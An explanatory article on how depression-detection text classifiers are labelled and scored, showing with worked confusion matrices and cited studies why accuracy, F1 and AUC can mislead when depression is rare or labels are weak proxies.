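# Why high benchmark accuracy does not guarantee that a depression-detection text classifier behaves as its developers expect

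## How a depression-detection classifier is built and scored

A depression detector is a program that reads something a person wrote or said, such as a social media post, a text message or an interview transcript, and outputs either a score between 0 and 1 for "depressed" or a yes or no. Researchers hope detectors will find depressed people whom doctors miss. Most of the research is recent. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) collects 123 publications, 95 of which appeared in 2020 or later. Researchers train and compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets in which every text or person has a label. A high benchmark figure is the usual evidence that a detector works.

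### The condition and the questionnaires

*Depression*, by the World Health Organization (WHO), describes clinical depression as a low mood, or a loss of pleasure or interest in activities, that lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Sleep and appetite may change, and the person may feel tired, worthless or hopeless, concentrate badly or think about dying. Clinicians diagnose depression in an interview. Interviews are slow and expensive, so most detector studies rely on a questionnaire instead, usually one of two versions of the Patient Health Questionnaire.

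The PHQ-9 has nine questions, one for each symptom of depression in the American diagnostic manual: loss of interest, low mood, sleep, energy, appetite, feeling like a failure, concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. People rate how often each one bothered them over the last two weeks, from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question on death and self-harm, so its maximum is 24. Researchers increasingly prefer the PHQ-8, according to *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, because most people who score above 0 on that question are not suicidal.

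A total of 10 or more is the usual positive screen on both versions. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, checked that cut-off against interviews by mental health professionals with 580 primary care patients, 41 of whom had major depression. It identified 88% of the patients with major depression and correctly ruled out 88% of those without it. A cut-off of 9 raised the first figure to 95% and lowered the second to 84%, while a cut-off of 15 gave 68% and 95%. Ten is therefore a compromise between detecting depression and avoiding false positives, and other values would be defensible.

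A total of 10 is also not a diagnosis. The PHQ-9's rule for major depression requires at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. A person can reach 10 points with five answers of "more than half the days", or with one such answer and eight of "several days". The second person falls well short of five symptoms. In a telephone survey of 198,678 US adults, *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) found that 17,040 people scored 10 or above. By the questionnaire's diagnostic rule, 49.7% of them had major depression and 23.9% had another depressive disorder. Nearly all the rest had low mood or loss of interest but did not meet the rule for either.

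### One post through the pipeline

Suppose a woman writes online: "Third week of lying awake till four. I can't see what any of it is for." That same week she fills in the PHQ-9 for a study and her total is 14. Since 14 is above 10, the researchers give her post the label 1, for depressed. (Many datasets take their labels from much weaker evidence than a questionnaire.)

The detector first has to turn the post into numbers. Older detectors count words, or count how many words fall into categories such as negative emotion. Newer ones cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represent each token as a long list of numbers, and adjust each list in the light of the surrounding tokens. Either way the calculation ends in a single number z, which a standard formula squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

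$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If z is 0.5 for this post, the score s is about 0.62. Training then compares the score with the label y (1 or 0) by means of a penalty, the loss:

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln s + (1-y)\ln(1-s)\,\right]$$

A score of 0.62 gives a loss of about 0.48 if the label is 1 and about 0.97 if the label is 0. The training software goes through all the labelled texts many times, changing the detector's internal weights a little at each step to reduce the average loss. The loss formula includes only the score and the label, not symptoms such as sleeplessness or hopelessness, so any feature of a text that helps predict the label will reduce the loss, whether or not it relates to a symptom.

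The weights stay fixed after training. The detector gives each new post a score, and a cut-off turns that score into a decision. The post above is flagged at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The developer chooses this cut-off, which is separate from the 10-point cut-off on the questionnaire that was used to produce the label.

The example did not specify whether the detector judges posts or the people who write them. A post-level detector classifies each text separately. A person-level detector gives one answer per person, either by reading all of their text together or by combining the scores of separate posts. The choice changes what a percentage means, since a writer with 200 posts counts as 200 cases in a post-level test and as one in a person-level test. The most widely used benchmark, DAIC-WOZ, is person-level. It holds transcripts and recordings of 189 interviews conducted by an on-screen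 virtual agent, with PHQ-8 labels. Another benchmark, the eRisk 2025 test set, consists of people's online writing. *R-GCRED*, which reports tests of one detector on both, lists 57 depressed people among the 189 in DAIC-WOZ and 102 among the 909 in eRisk.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Most recent detectors start from a language model, a neural network that has already learned patterns of word use from large amounts of unlabelled text. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) groups all these models together, but developers use them in two quite different ways.

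Developers usually fine-tune BERT, a fairly small model that processes each word in the context of the words on both sides, and relatives such as RoBERTa. To do this, they add a small output layer and continue the training on labelled posts, with a loss like the one above. With a GPT-style large language model, they can instead write a prompt, an instruction such as "Does this diary entry suggest that its writer is depressed?", perhaps with a few worked examples, and read the reply. Prompting needs no labelled training set and does not change the model's weights. It also does not produce a score by default, so the developer has to ask for a number or look up the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes".

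Labelled data still seem to help. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, describes a study in which Lho and colleagues used a language model on hospital patients' answers to a sentence-completion test. The AUC, a measure of ranking explained below, was 0.720 with no examples in the prompt and 0.754 with a few. It rose to 0.841 when the researchers trained a separate classifier on the model's numerical representations of the text. Large models can also be fine-tuned. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and reached an accuracy of 0.902 on personal diaries.

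### Counting right and wrong answers

Every common measure except the AUC comes from four counts, which together make up a confusion matrix. Take an invented test on 100 people, 30 of them depressed according to their labels:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Not depressed | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The 9 are missed cases (false negatives) and the 7 are false alarms (false positives). The measures divide these counts in different ways:

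| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all answers that are right | (21 + 63) / 100 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of depressed people flagged | 21 / 30 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | share of non-depressed people left unflagged | 63 / 70 | 0.90 |
| Precision | share of flagged people who are depressed | 21 / 28 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 | 0.80 |

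F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 2 × 0.75 × 0.70 / (0.75 + 0.70) = 0.72. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everybody or by flagging only the most obvious case. The same calculation for the non-depressed group, with the roles of the two groups swapped, gives 0.89. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, here 0.81. Papers that report "F1" do not always make clear whether they mean the depressed group's F1 or macro-F1, which differ by nine points in this example.

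The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated from the scores themselves. Pairing each of the 30 depressed people with each of the 70 others gives 2,100 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the depressed person has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scores would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every depressed person scored above every non-depressed one. The name comes from an equivalent definition, the area under the curve of sensitivity plotted against 1 minus specificity at every possible cut-off. Changing the cut-off therefore changes everything in the table above but not the AUC. If a detector only answers yes or no, pairs with the same answer count as ties, and the AUC equals the balanced accuracy.

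### Where the test data come from

A detector with enough adjustable weights can memorise its training texts, so developers divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set, then use the development set to compare versions of the detector and choose settings, including the cut-off. They should use the test set only once, at the end. In a 2023 study by Sood that Fisher and colleagues list, the three parts held 399, 108 and 119 people. When data are scarcer, researchers often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been used for testing.

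Both methods keep the test texts out of training, but the test and training texts still come from the same source. The same recruiters found the people, the same interviewer or website prompted the words, and the same procedure produced the labels. External tests, which use data from a different source, are uncommon. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies of detectors for text or speech and reports that eight tested only on data from the training source, although its summary table marks four of the ten as validated on other data. On either count, most of the studies did not include an external test.

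### How good detectors look on paper

Fisher and colleagues pooled results from 50 independent studies. They excluded work based only on social media and used the best model from each study that reported several. Accuracy averaged 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.83. Precision averaged 0.78, recall 0.76 and AUC 0.79. Balanced accuracy was lower, at 0.71. Each average rests on a different subset of studies (43 reported accuracy, but only 16 gave a usable balanced accuracy), so the gap between 0.80 and 0.71 may partly reflect differences between those subsets. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if detectors do better on the non-depressed majority than on depressed people.

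Accuracy in single studies varied widely around these averages, from 0.53 for Spanish answers to the question "how do you feel today?" to 0.99 for Russian essays about the writer's life and expectations. Almost none of this variation is sampling noise. Among text sources, accuracy was highest for clinical interviews (0.84) and lowest for conversations between therapists and patients (0.70), perhaps because a structured interview asks about mood directly. Detectors built on BERT-like models averaged 0.81, the same as detectors built on older methods such as logistic regression.

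Two other meta-analyses report the correlation r between predictions and labels. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found a correlation of 0.605 across 15 models with labels from clinicians or the PHQ-9. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (Phiri, Makowa and colleagues, 2025) covered social media, which Fisher and colleagues excluded, and found 0.630 across 36 studies. If the two groups are the same size and have the same error rate, these correlations correspond to a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.80, so the three analyses roughly agree.

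Individual papers often report higher scores. In Arias de la Torre and colleagues' review, the BERT-type text detectors had AUCs from 0.85 to 0.95, which the reviewers call comparable to the PHQ-9's performance. That comparison is odd, because nearly all of the ten studies used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 to make their labels. Nusrat, Shahzad and Jamal (2024), in *Multi Class Depression Detection Through Tweets using Artificial Intelligence*, report an accuracy of 0.96 for a BERT model. They collected tweets by searching for phrases from expert-checked word lists, stripped out links, usernames and punctuation, labelled the tweets with the help of the same lists, and trained the model to sort them into five types of depression, such as postpartum and psychotic. Sorting tweets by type is a different task from telling depressed people from others, which a reader who sees only the 0.96 in the abstract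 could easily miss.

Accuracy measures how often a detector's flags match the labels, after a cut-off has reduced every score to a yes or a no. Most studies calculate it on texts from the same source as the training data. This calculation does not test whether the detector recognises symptoms of depression, though developers usually take an accuracy of 0.96, or even 0.80, to mean that it does. It also does not test whether the scores are calibrated (about 95 of every 100 people with a score of 0.95 are depressed) or whether the detector will do about as well on another website, in another clinic or next year, both of which developers tend to assume.

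## What accuracy, F1 and AUC leave out when depression is rare

Accuracy, F1 and AUC each reduce a detector's results to one number, so detectors that behave very differently can get the same score. These scores are most likely to mislead when depressed people are a small minority, as they are in the general population.

### A detector with 90% accuracy among 10,000 adults

According to WHO's *World mental health today* (2025), 5.7% of people aged 20 and over had a depressive disorder in 2021. In a group of 10,000 adults with that prevalence, 570 are depressed and 9,430 are not. Suppose that a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% reads something by each of them. That would be a very good detector by published standards: its balanced accuracy is 0.90, against an average of 0.71 in Fisher and colleagues' meta-analysis. Its results are as follows:

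| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 513 | 57 | 570 |
| Not depressed | 943 | 8,487 | 9,430 |
| Total | 1,456 | 8,544 | 10,000 |

The detector is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 people, so its accuracy is 90%. Its precision is 513 / 1,456, or 35%, so nearly two out of three people it flags are not depressed. The detector has the same 10% error rate in both groups, but because far more people are not depressed, it wrongly flags 943 of those 9,430 people and correctly flags only 513 of the 570 who are depressed.

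A program that never flags anyone does better on accuracy. It is right about all 9,430 people who are not depressed and wrong about the other 570, which gives 94.3%. Its accuracy always equals 1 minus the prevalence, so an accuracy figure means little without that baseline for comparison. Accuracy is a reasonable measure when the two groups are about the same size and the two kinds of error are about equally serious. Depression screening usually meets neither condition. *What type of happiness are you looking for?* (Arseniev-Koehler, Mozgai and Scherer, 2018) argues that missing a depressed person is the most serious error in most mental health settings.

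A precision of 35% can still be useful. A flag raises an adult's chance of being depressed from 5.7% to 35%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.7%. Clinicians who interviewed only the flagged people would reach 513 of the 570 depressed adults with about a seventh of the interviews needed to interview everyone. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues likewise note that even a screening tool with low specificity spares some people a longer assessment. The PHQ-9 also needs this kind of follow-up. In its original study of 580 patients, a sensitivity and specificity of 88% correspond to about 36 true positives and 65 false positives, a precision of 36%. It is a mistake, however, to read a flag as a diagnosis or to expect the precision from a benchmark to hold in the general population.

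### How precision depends on prevalence

Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence. Depressed people make up a share p of the group and the detector flags a share Se of them, so correct flags amount to Se × p of everyone tested. The others make up 1 − p, and the detector wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of them. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

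For the 10,000 adults, this is 0.0513 / (0.0513 + 0.0943), or 0.35. The next table applies the same detector to three groups of 10,000 people. The clinic's 20% prevalence is an assumption, since clinics differ widely.

| Group | Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 5.7% | 513 | 943 | 35% | 0.51 | 90% | 94.3% |
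| Clinic (assumed) | 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% | 0.78 | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced benchmark | 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 0.90 | 90% | 50% |

The detector is the same in every row. A paper that tested it on balanced data could truthfully report a precision of 90%, but only about one in three of the detector's flags would be correct in the general population. (Precision falls slightly further, to 33%, with the more recent WHO estimate of 5.2% of adults for 2023, cited in TherapyRoute's *Depression statistics worldwide*.) Unbalanced benchmarks still tend to include a far larger share of depressed people than the general population does. The share in DAIC-WOZ is 57 of 189, which would give this detector a precision of about 80%. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first eRisk depression dataset had 137 depressed users among 892,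 which would give a precision of 62%.

When a condition is rare, precision depends mostly on how the detector handles people who do not have it. Catching every depressed person in the general population, with specificity still at 90%, would raise precision only from 35% to 38%. Raising precision to 90% with sensitivity unchanged would take a specificity of about 99.4%, or 57 false flags instead of 943.

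Adding more non-depressed people to a test lowers precision but leaves sensitivity unchanged, because sensitivity is calculated only from the depressed group. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues get this backwards when they write that sensitivity depends on prevalence and that positive predictive value, another name for precision, deals with the problem. Sensitivity can still differ between two groups for other reasons, for example because one contains more severe cases. The table leaves out such differences, so real results in a new group could be better or worse than the formula predicts.

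### A model with 68% accuracy and an F1 of 13%

Novikova and Shkaruta (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the DAIC-WOZ interviews for *DECK*, a study mainly about how detectors react to added sentences. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the model had an accuracy of 68.42%, an F1 of 13.07% and an AUC of 51.01%. Judged by accuracy alone, it might seem a mediocre detector that is right about two times out of three.

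The test set held 1,994 utterances by depressed people and 4,703 by others, 6,697 in all, and these numbers are enough to recover the full confusion matrix. An accuracy of 68.42% leaves 2,115 wrong answers. F1 can be written in terms of correct flags and wrong answers alone:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct flags}}{2 \times \text{correct flags} + \text{missed cases} + \text{false flags}}$$

The model's 2,115 wrong answers consist of missed cases and false flags. Given its F1 of 0.1307, it flagged 159 utterances correctly. It therefore missed 1,835 depressed utterances and wrongly flagged 280 others, for a sensitivity of 8% and a specificity of 94%.

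The model did worse than two simple rules that ignore the text. Flagging nothing would have given a higher accuracy (70.2%), and flagging everything would have given a higher F1 (45.9%). The model's flags were right 36% of the time, in a test set where 30% of the utterances came from depressed people. It had learned to answer "not depressed" nearly always, which looked like moderate success because most of the utterances came from people who were not depressed.

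The task was very hard. Novikova and Shkaruta split the interviews into single utterances, and each utterance's label reflects the speaker's questionnaire total. A depressed person's answer about where they come from therefore counts as a depressed case. A detector that read the whole interview would have had much more evidence. The difficulty of the task explains the low F1, but it doesn't make the accuracy any more informative.

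The same pattern occurs outside DAIC-WOZ. Fisher and colleagues list a 2024 study in which de Hond and colleagues looked for depression in emails from cancer patients to their care teams. Diagnosis codes in the health records marked 127 of the 4,070 patients as depressed. Accuracy was 0.925, but never flagging anyone in that sample would give 0.969. Recall was 0.13 and F1 was 0.091. The table in the review also lists a precision of 0.925, which must be a mistake, because the recall and F1 together imply a precision of about 0.07.

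### F1 and the detector that always answers "depressed"

F1's main merit is that it would have exposed both of these models. The formula above does not include the number of people the detector correctly leaves unflagged, so a large, easy majority cannot raise F1. For example, a detector that never flags anyone has an F1 of 0.

The reverse fault gets through more easily. If a detector always answers "depressed", its sensitivity is 100% and its precision equals the prevalence, so its F1 is

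$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

A detector that labels everyone depressed ignores its input, yet its F1 on balanced data is 1 / 1.5, or 67%, well above the 50% expected from coin-flipping. In the general population its F1 would be only 11%, so the problem mainly affects benchmarks where depressed people make up half or more of the data. Macro-F1 helps because it averages the F1 scores for the two groups. This detector has an F1 of 0 for the non-depressed group, so its macro-F1 on balanced data is 33%.

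Some published detectors have an F1 only slightly higher than they would get by always answering "depressed". Tlachac and colleagues (2022), also in Fisher and colleagues' table, tested a BERT-based detector on free responses from a sample of 302 people, 47% of them depressed. Its F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.64 for always answering "depressed". The detector flagged 97% of the depressed people, but also 83% of the others. Its accuracy of 0.55 reflected this problem more clearly than its F1 did.

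F1 also gives equal weight to a missed case and a false flag, because its formula adds the two together. A second detector for the 10,000 adults might have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97.1%. It would miss 285 depressed people where the first missed 57, and wrongly flag about 270 people where the first wrongly flagged 943. Both detectors have an F1 of 0.51, and the second has the higher accuracy (94.4% against 90%), even though it misses five times as many depressed people. Which detector is better depends on what happens to the people each one flags or misses, and neither metric includes that information.

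Human judges and models can have similar F1 scores but trade sensitivity against precision differently. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues describe a comparison by Resnik and colleagues in which three clinical psychologists and several models judged depression from people's writing, with a questionnaire as the standard. The psychologists had sensitivities of 0.83, 0.83 and 0.66 and precisions of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.33. The models had an average sensitivity of 0.50 and an average precision of 0.47. Those figures correspond to F1 scores of about 0.52, 0.47 and 0.44 for the psychologists and 0.48 for the models, but the psychologists caught more of the depressed writers and raised more false alarms.

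### AUC and the position of the cut-off

The AUC avoids several of these problems. A detector that flags everyone and one that flags no one both score 0.5. The AUC compares depressed and non-depressed people pair by pair, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. That makes it useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a cut-off, or across datasets with different prevalence.

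The AUC does not show which cut-off to use, but anyone who uses a detector to flag people has to pick one. Suppose three depressed people score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and three people without depression score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Every depressed person scores higher than everyone without depression, so the AUC is a perfect 1. At the common default cut-off of 0.5, however, the detector flags nobody, while a cut-off of 0.3 would separate the two groups completely. This can easily happen in practice, because a detector trained on data with few depressed people reduces its average loss by giving low scores to nearly everyone.

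A cut-off can also be too low. In a Korean study by Oh and colleagues (2024), which Fisher and colleagues include, the detector had an AUC of 0.85 on clinical interviews. At the cut-off used, its sensitivity was 0.96 and its specificity 0.25, so it flagged three quarters of the people who were not depressed. These people had other psychiatric illnesses, which made them a difficult comparison group. The F1 was 0.877, almost the same as the 0.876 that would come from flagging all 77 people in the sample, 60 of whom were depressed.

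AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it cannot show how precision changes with prevalence. If the hypothetical detector's scores separate depressed from non-depressed people equally well in all three groups in the table above, its AUC is the same in each, while its precision ranges from 35% to 90%. AUC also averages over cut-offs that nobody would use. Half of the curve's horizontal axis covers cut-offs that flag more than half of all non-depressed people, which would mean over 4,700 false flags among the 10,000 adults. A detector can gain AUC by ranking people better in that region without improving at the cut-offs a clinic could use. Two detectors with equal AUCs can also flag different people.

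How a study calculated its AUC also matters. The code that Novikova and Shkaruta published calculates it from the model's yes-or-no answers instead of its scores. Their 51.01% is therefore the average of a sensitivity of 8% and a specificity of 94%, and unlike a standard AUC, it depends on the cut-off. The scores may have ranked the utterances better than that.

### What reviews found about the choice of metrics

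Most researchers in the field know about class imbalance, a large difference in size between the groups. Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, reviewed 47 studies and found that 74.5% used metrics suited to imbalanced data. The others relied on accuracy without addressing the imbalance. Some researchers balance the data to correct for this. If they balance only the training set, the test set can still reflect the original prevalence. If they balance the test set as well, a detector that never flags anyone no longer gets high accuracy, but precision is then measured on a group in which half the people are depressed.

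If a paper reports both recall and specificity, readers can spot a classifier that never flags anyone, which has a recall of 0, or one that always answers "depressed", which has a specificity of 0. Incomplete reporting makes such checks difficult. Of the 50 independent studies that Fisher and colleagues pooled, 33 contributed a recall figure, 28 a precision and 14 an AUC. The reviewers warn that high accuracy on imbalanced data may only reflect the non-depressed majority. In their own analysis, however, the balance of the sample did not significantly predict accuracy, so there is limited support for the idea that this effect explains differences between studies. Under their quality criteria, a study loses credit if one group is more than ten times as large as another. That is sensible for training, but a representative sample of adults would fail because it would have more than 16 non-depressed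 people for every depressed one.

Bleuze and colleagues reviewed 201 studies that used language models to predict mental health conditions, 74% of which concerned depressive disorders. Of these papers, 93% reported standard classification metrics and 29.8% discussed class imbalance. Only 63% gave details such as class sizes, the time of data collection or the distribution of questionnaire scores, so at least 37% did not report class sizes. Without those, a reader cannot work out the accuracy of a detector that never flags anyone. None of the 201 papers described a rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting. Readers can therefore only estimate these systems' precision in actual use from the formula, by guessing the prevalence and assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

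## What the labels in depression datasets stand for

A high accuracy or AUC shows that a detector recognises depression only if the labels are right, and "depressed" means different things in different datasets. For example, the woman who wrote about lying awake till four scored 14 on the PHQ-9, so a dataset with questionnaire labels counts her as depressed. If she has never seen a doctor about it, a dataset that relies on diagnoses announced online would count her as not depressed, assuming it included her. An annotator who read only her post could label her either way.

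Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, counted the kinds of label used in 67 studies of social media published between 2022 and 2025. Human annotation accounted for 76.5% of the labels. This category covers people's judgements of a text and tags that researchers derived semi-automatically from the wording or from the "flair" Reddit users attach to their posts. Another 10.3% of the labels came from questionnaires, 7.4% from clinicians or medical records, and 5.9% from self-declared diagnoses. For more than four fifths of the labels, the researchers had neither a questionnaire nor a clinician's assessment of the writer.

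### Self-declared diagnoses and forum membership

A quick way to find depressed people online is to search for what they say about themselves. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) describes CLPsych, a Twitter dataset built by searching for statements of the form "I have been diagnosed with", reading the matches to remove false ones, and drawing controls of similar age and gender from a random pool of users. *Monitoring Depression Trend on Twitter during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) used a broader search that included profile phrases such as "depression fighter". The search found 2,575 users, and the controls were 2,575 others with no depression-related term in their profile or last 200 tweets.

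Such searches also catch jokes, song lyrics and people who recovered years ago. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026) points out that a matching phrase doesn't verify a diagnosis or show that the writer meant it literally. *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text* (2022) reviewed nearly 1,000 users from a Twitter dataset built this way and accepted only about 20% as genuine cases with a recent diagnosis. Because most earlier work had ignored timing, *RSDD-Time* (MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues, 2018) annotated 598 Reddit posts for when the diagnosis happened and whether the writer still had the condition. *WPG-MoE* (2026) found errors in the self-report flag of SWDD, a Chinese dataset of some 23,000 users, and had to correct the flag before running experiments.

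The opposite error, labelling someone with depression as a control, is harder to see. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues note that a search for declared diagnoses misses people who keep quiet because of stigma and people who do not realise that their symptoms amount to depression. Some of them end up among the controls. *I Haven't Been Diagnosed, but I Should Be* (Rutter, Howard and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,123 Twitter users, and 42% said that a clinician had at some time diagnosed them with depression. These respondents are unlikely to be typical, but even a fraction of that share would put many diagnosed people into a randomly drawn control group.

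The same survey also provides the best evidence for self-declared labels. On a version of the PHQ-9, people who reported a diagnosis averaged 12.1 points, people who answered "No, but I should be" averaged 12.0, and people who answered "No" averaged 5.9. The pattern among students at an American university was similar (10.6, 11.6 and 5.0). So people who say they have depression have far more symptoms on average, but individual scores vary widely. If totals are roughly normally distributed, the reported standard deviation of 6.7 implies that about a third of the diagnosed panel members were below 10 at the time. They were also answering a survey, which is different from telling their followers.

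Joining a support forum or following a support group's account is weaker evidence of depression. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, point out that such groups also attract clinicians, campaigners and carers. Depressed people who never join such a group count as controls.

### Annotators' judgements of a post

Annotators see only the text, so they may label someone "depressed" for vividly describing one terrible weekend, and they will not give that label to a depressed person who posts about football.

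Untrained annotators also disagree with one another. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues showed crowd workers 1,523 excerpts of about 100 words from interviews with 140 people, and three workers rated each excerpt for signs of depression. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median rating for each excerpt correlated only 0.29 with the speaker's PHQ-8 total. The three psychologists in Resnik's comparison had an agreement of 0.72 on people's writing, so expertise seems to help, but most of their "depressed" verdicts did not match the questionnaire.

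PRIMATE is a dataset of 2,003 posts from a Reddit forum for help with depression. Five crowd workers marked each post for the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, and the reported agreement among annotators was 85% after mental health professionals became involved. In *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias noticed that their detectors did poorly on loss of interest or pleasure (anhedonia), one of the two core symptoms, and suspected that the labels were at fault. One of the three researchers, a clinical psychology intern, re-read 170 posts and marked whether each one mentioned anhedonia and whether it gave clear evidence of it.

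Her agreement with the original labels, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 9% on the looser standard and 3% on the stricter one. In most of the disagreements, the crowd workers had marked a post as showing anhedonia and she found no sign of it. She confirmed only 27% of the original positive labels on the looser standard and 9% on the stricter one. A small BERT-type detector trained on PRIMATE had an F1 of 0.58 against the original labels, 0.42 against her looser labels and 0.18 against her stricter ones. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing somebody else's symptoms, which also shows that a support forum attracts people who are not depressed themselves.

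Anhedonia is hard to define, and one annotator's reading is not final. Milintsevich and colleagues also chose only posts where their detector had got at least one symptom wrong. This probably matters less than it sounds, because it excluded only 30 of the 200 validation posts. More generally, 85% agreement among annotators did not make the labels correct.

Language models now do some of the labelling. In *BanglishDepYT* (2026), a small model labelled 101,000 Bengali YouTube comments after a trial on 1,000 comments with human labels. Its labels matched the human ones on 81% of the trial comments (kappa 0.61). At that rate, a detector that reproduced the model's labels perfectly would still differ from human readers on about one comment in five. The readers were also judging whether a comment expressed personal distress, rather than whether its writer had depression.

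### Questionnaire totals and clinicians' diagnoses

Questionnaire labels are at least based on the writer's answers about symptoms, but a detector trained to predict them also learns their errors. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues put the sensitivity of the PHQ-8 in later studies closer to 77% than to the 88% reported in the original PHQ-9 study, so a detector that matched every PHQ-8 label could still miss almost a quarter of depressed people.

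People who play down their symptoms can fall below the cut-off. In a set of 698 interviews from the project that produced DAIC-WOZ, 27% of participants had a PHQ-8 total of 0 or 1. Resnik and colleagues have suggested excluding people with such low scores from studies because their answers may reflect a wish to look well. One participant below the cut-off described a past diagnosis of depression as something to "keep in check" for life. "Not depressed" may be the right label for that person's last two weeks, but their language could still resemble a depressed person's. Conversely, someone whose poor sleep, tiredness and lost appetite come from a physical illness can reach the 10-point cut-off.

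Researchers choose the cut-off score that separates patients labelled depressed from the rest. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) labels one interview dataset, PDCH, in three ways, using cut-offs of 8, 17 and 24 on the Hamilton scale, which a clinician fills in. A patient who scores 12 is labelled depressed under the first cut-off but not under the other two.

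When labels come from a questionnaire, the text may contain no sign of what the questionnaire recorded. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked whether each of 382 dialogues contained enough evidence to judge each symptom. Depending on the model and the prompt, between 69.2% and 96.9% of the predictions that matched the label lacked sufficient support in the dialogue. Some of these may be correct guesses that a symptom nobody mentioned was absent, but they still count as successes.

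A clinician can ask follow-up questions and rule out other causes. But clinical labels have one main weakness, which is that they miss people who never see a clinician or whose clinician never records the diagnosis. In the study of cancer patients' emails, diagnosis codes marked only 3% of patients as depressed, below the WHO's figure of 5.7% for adults in general, so the records had probably missed many cases. Clinicians also disagree about who is depressed. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) notes that two patients diagnosed with major depression may not share a single symptom. Labels drawn from medical records also depend on how someone read the notes. *Before the Labels* (2026), a study of suicidality in hospital records, found identical labels on passages that differed in timing, negation and certainty.

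Reviewers differ on whether a self-report questionnaire alone is an adequate label for depression. Zhang and colleagues accepted either a clinician's diagnosis or the PHQ-9 as a standard label. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) excluded datasets labelled only by self-report questionnaires, which rules out DAIC-WOZ.

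### Models trained on proxy labels and tested on patients

Ernala and colleagues directly tested how well easily collected labels can replace a diagnosis. They studied schizophrenia, so their results apply to depression only by analogy. They trained one model on 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation on Twitter, a second on 412 users who had declared a diagnosis, and a third on 153 users whose declarations two psychiatrists had judged genuine. The training data for each model also included matched controls. They trained a fourth model on diagnosed patients and screened healthy volunteers, then tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 other volunteers.

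| Label in training | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Declared a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Declared a diagnosis, judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that performed best on its own data performed worst on patients. Its AUC there was 0.20, so in four out of five pairs of a patient and a healthy volunteer, it gave the volunteer the higher score. It had learned how people in mental health campaigns write. The words "mental health", "illness" and "help" raised the score and swearing lowered it, so the model flagged a healthy volunteer who mentioned mental health and missed a patient who swore a lot.

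With 20 patients and 9 volunteers, there are only 180 patient-volunteer pairs to compare, so a model that guessed at random would usually have an AUC between 0.27 and 0.73. The second and third models are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and only the first did clearly worse than guessing. The platform also changed along with the labels. The three proxy models were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook, and the fourth model had the advantage of training on those same posts. Ernala and colleagues checked that the two platforms had similar vocabulary, but some of the drop may still be due to the platform.

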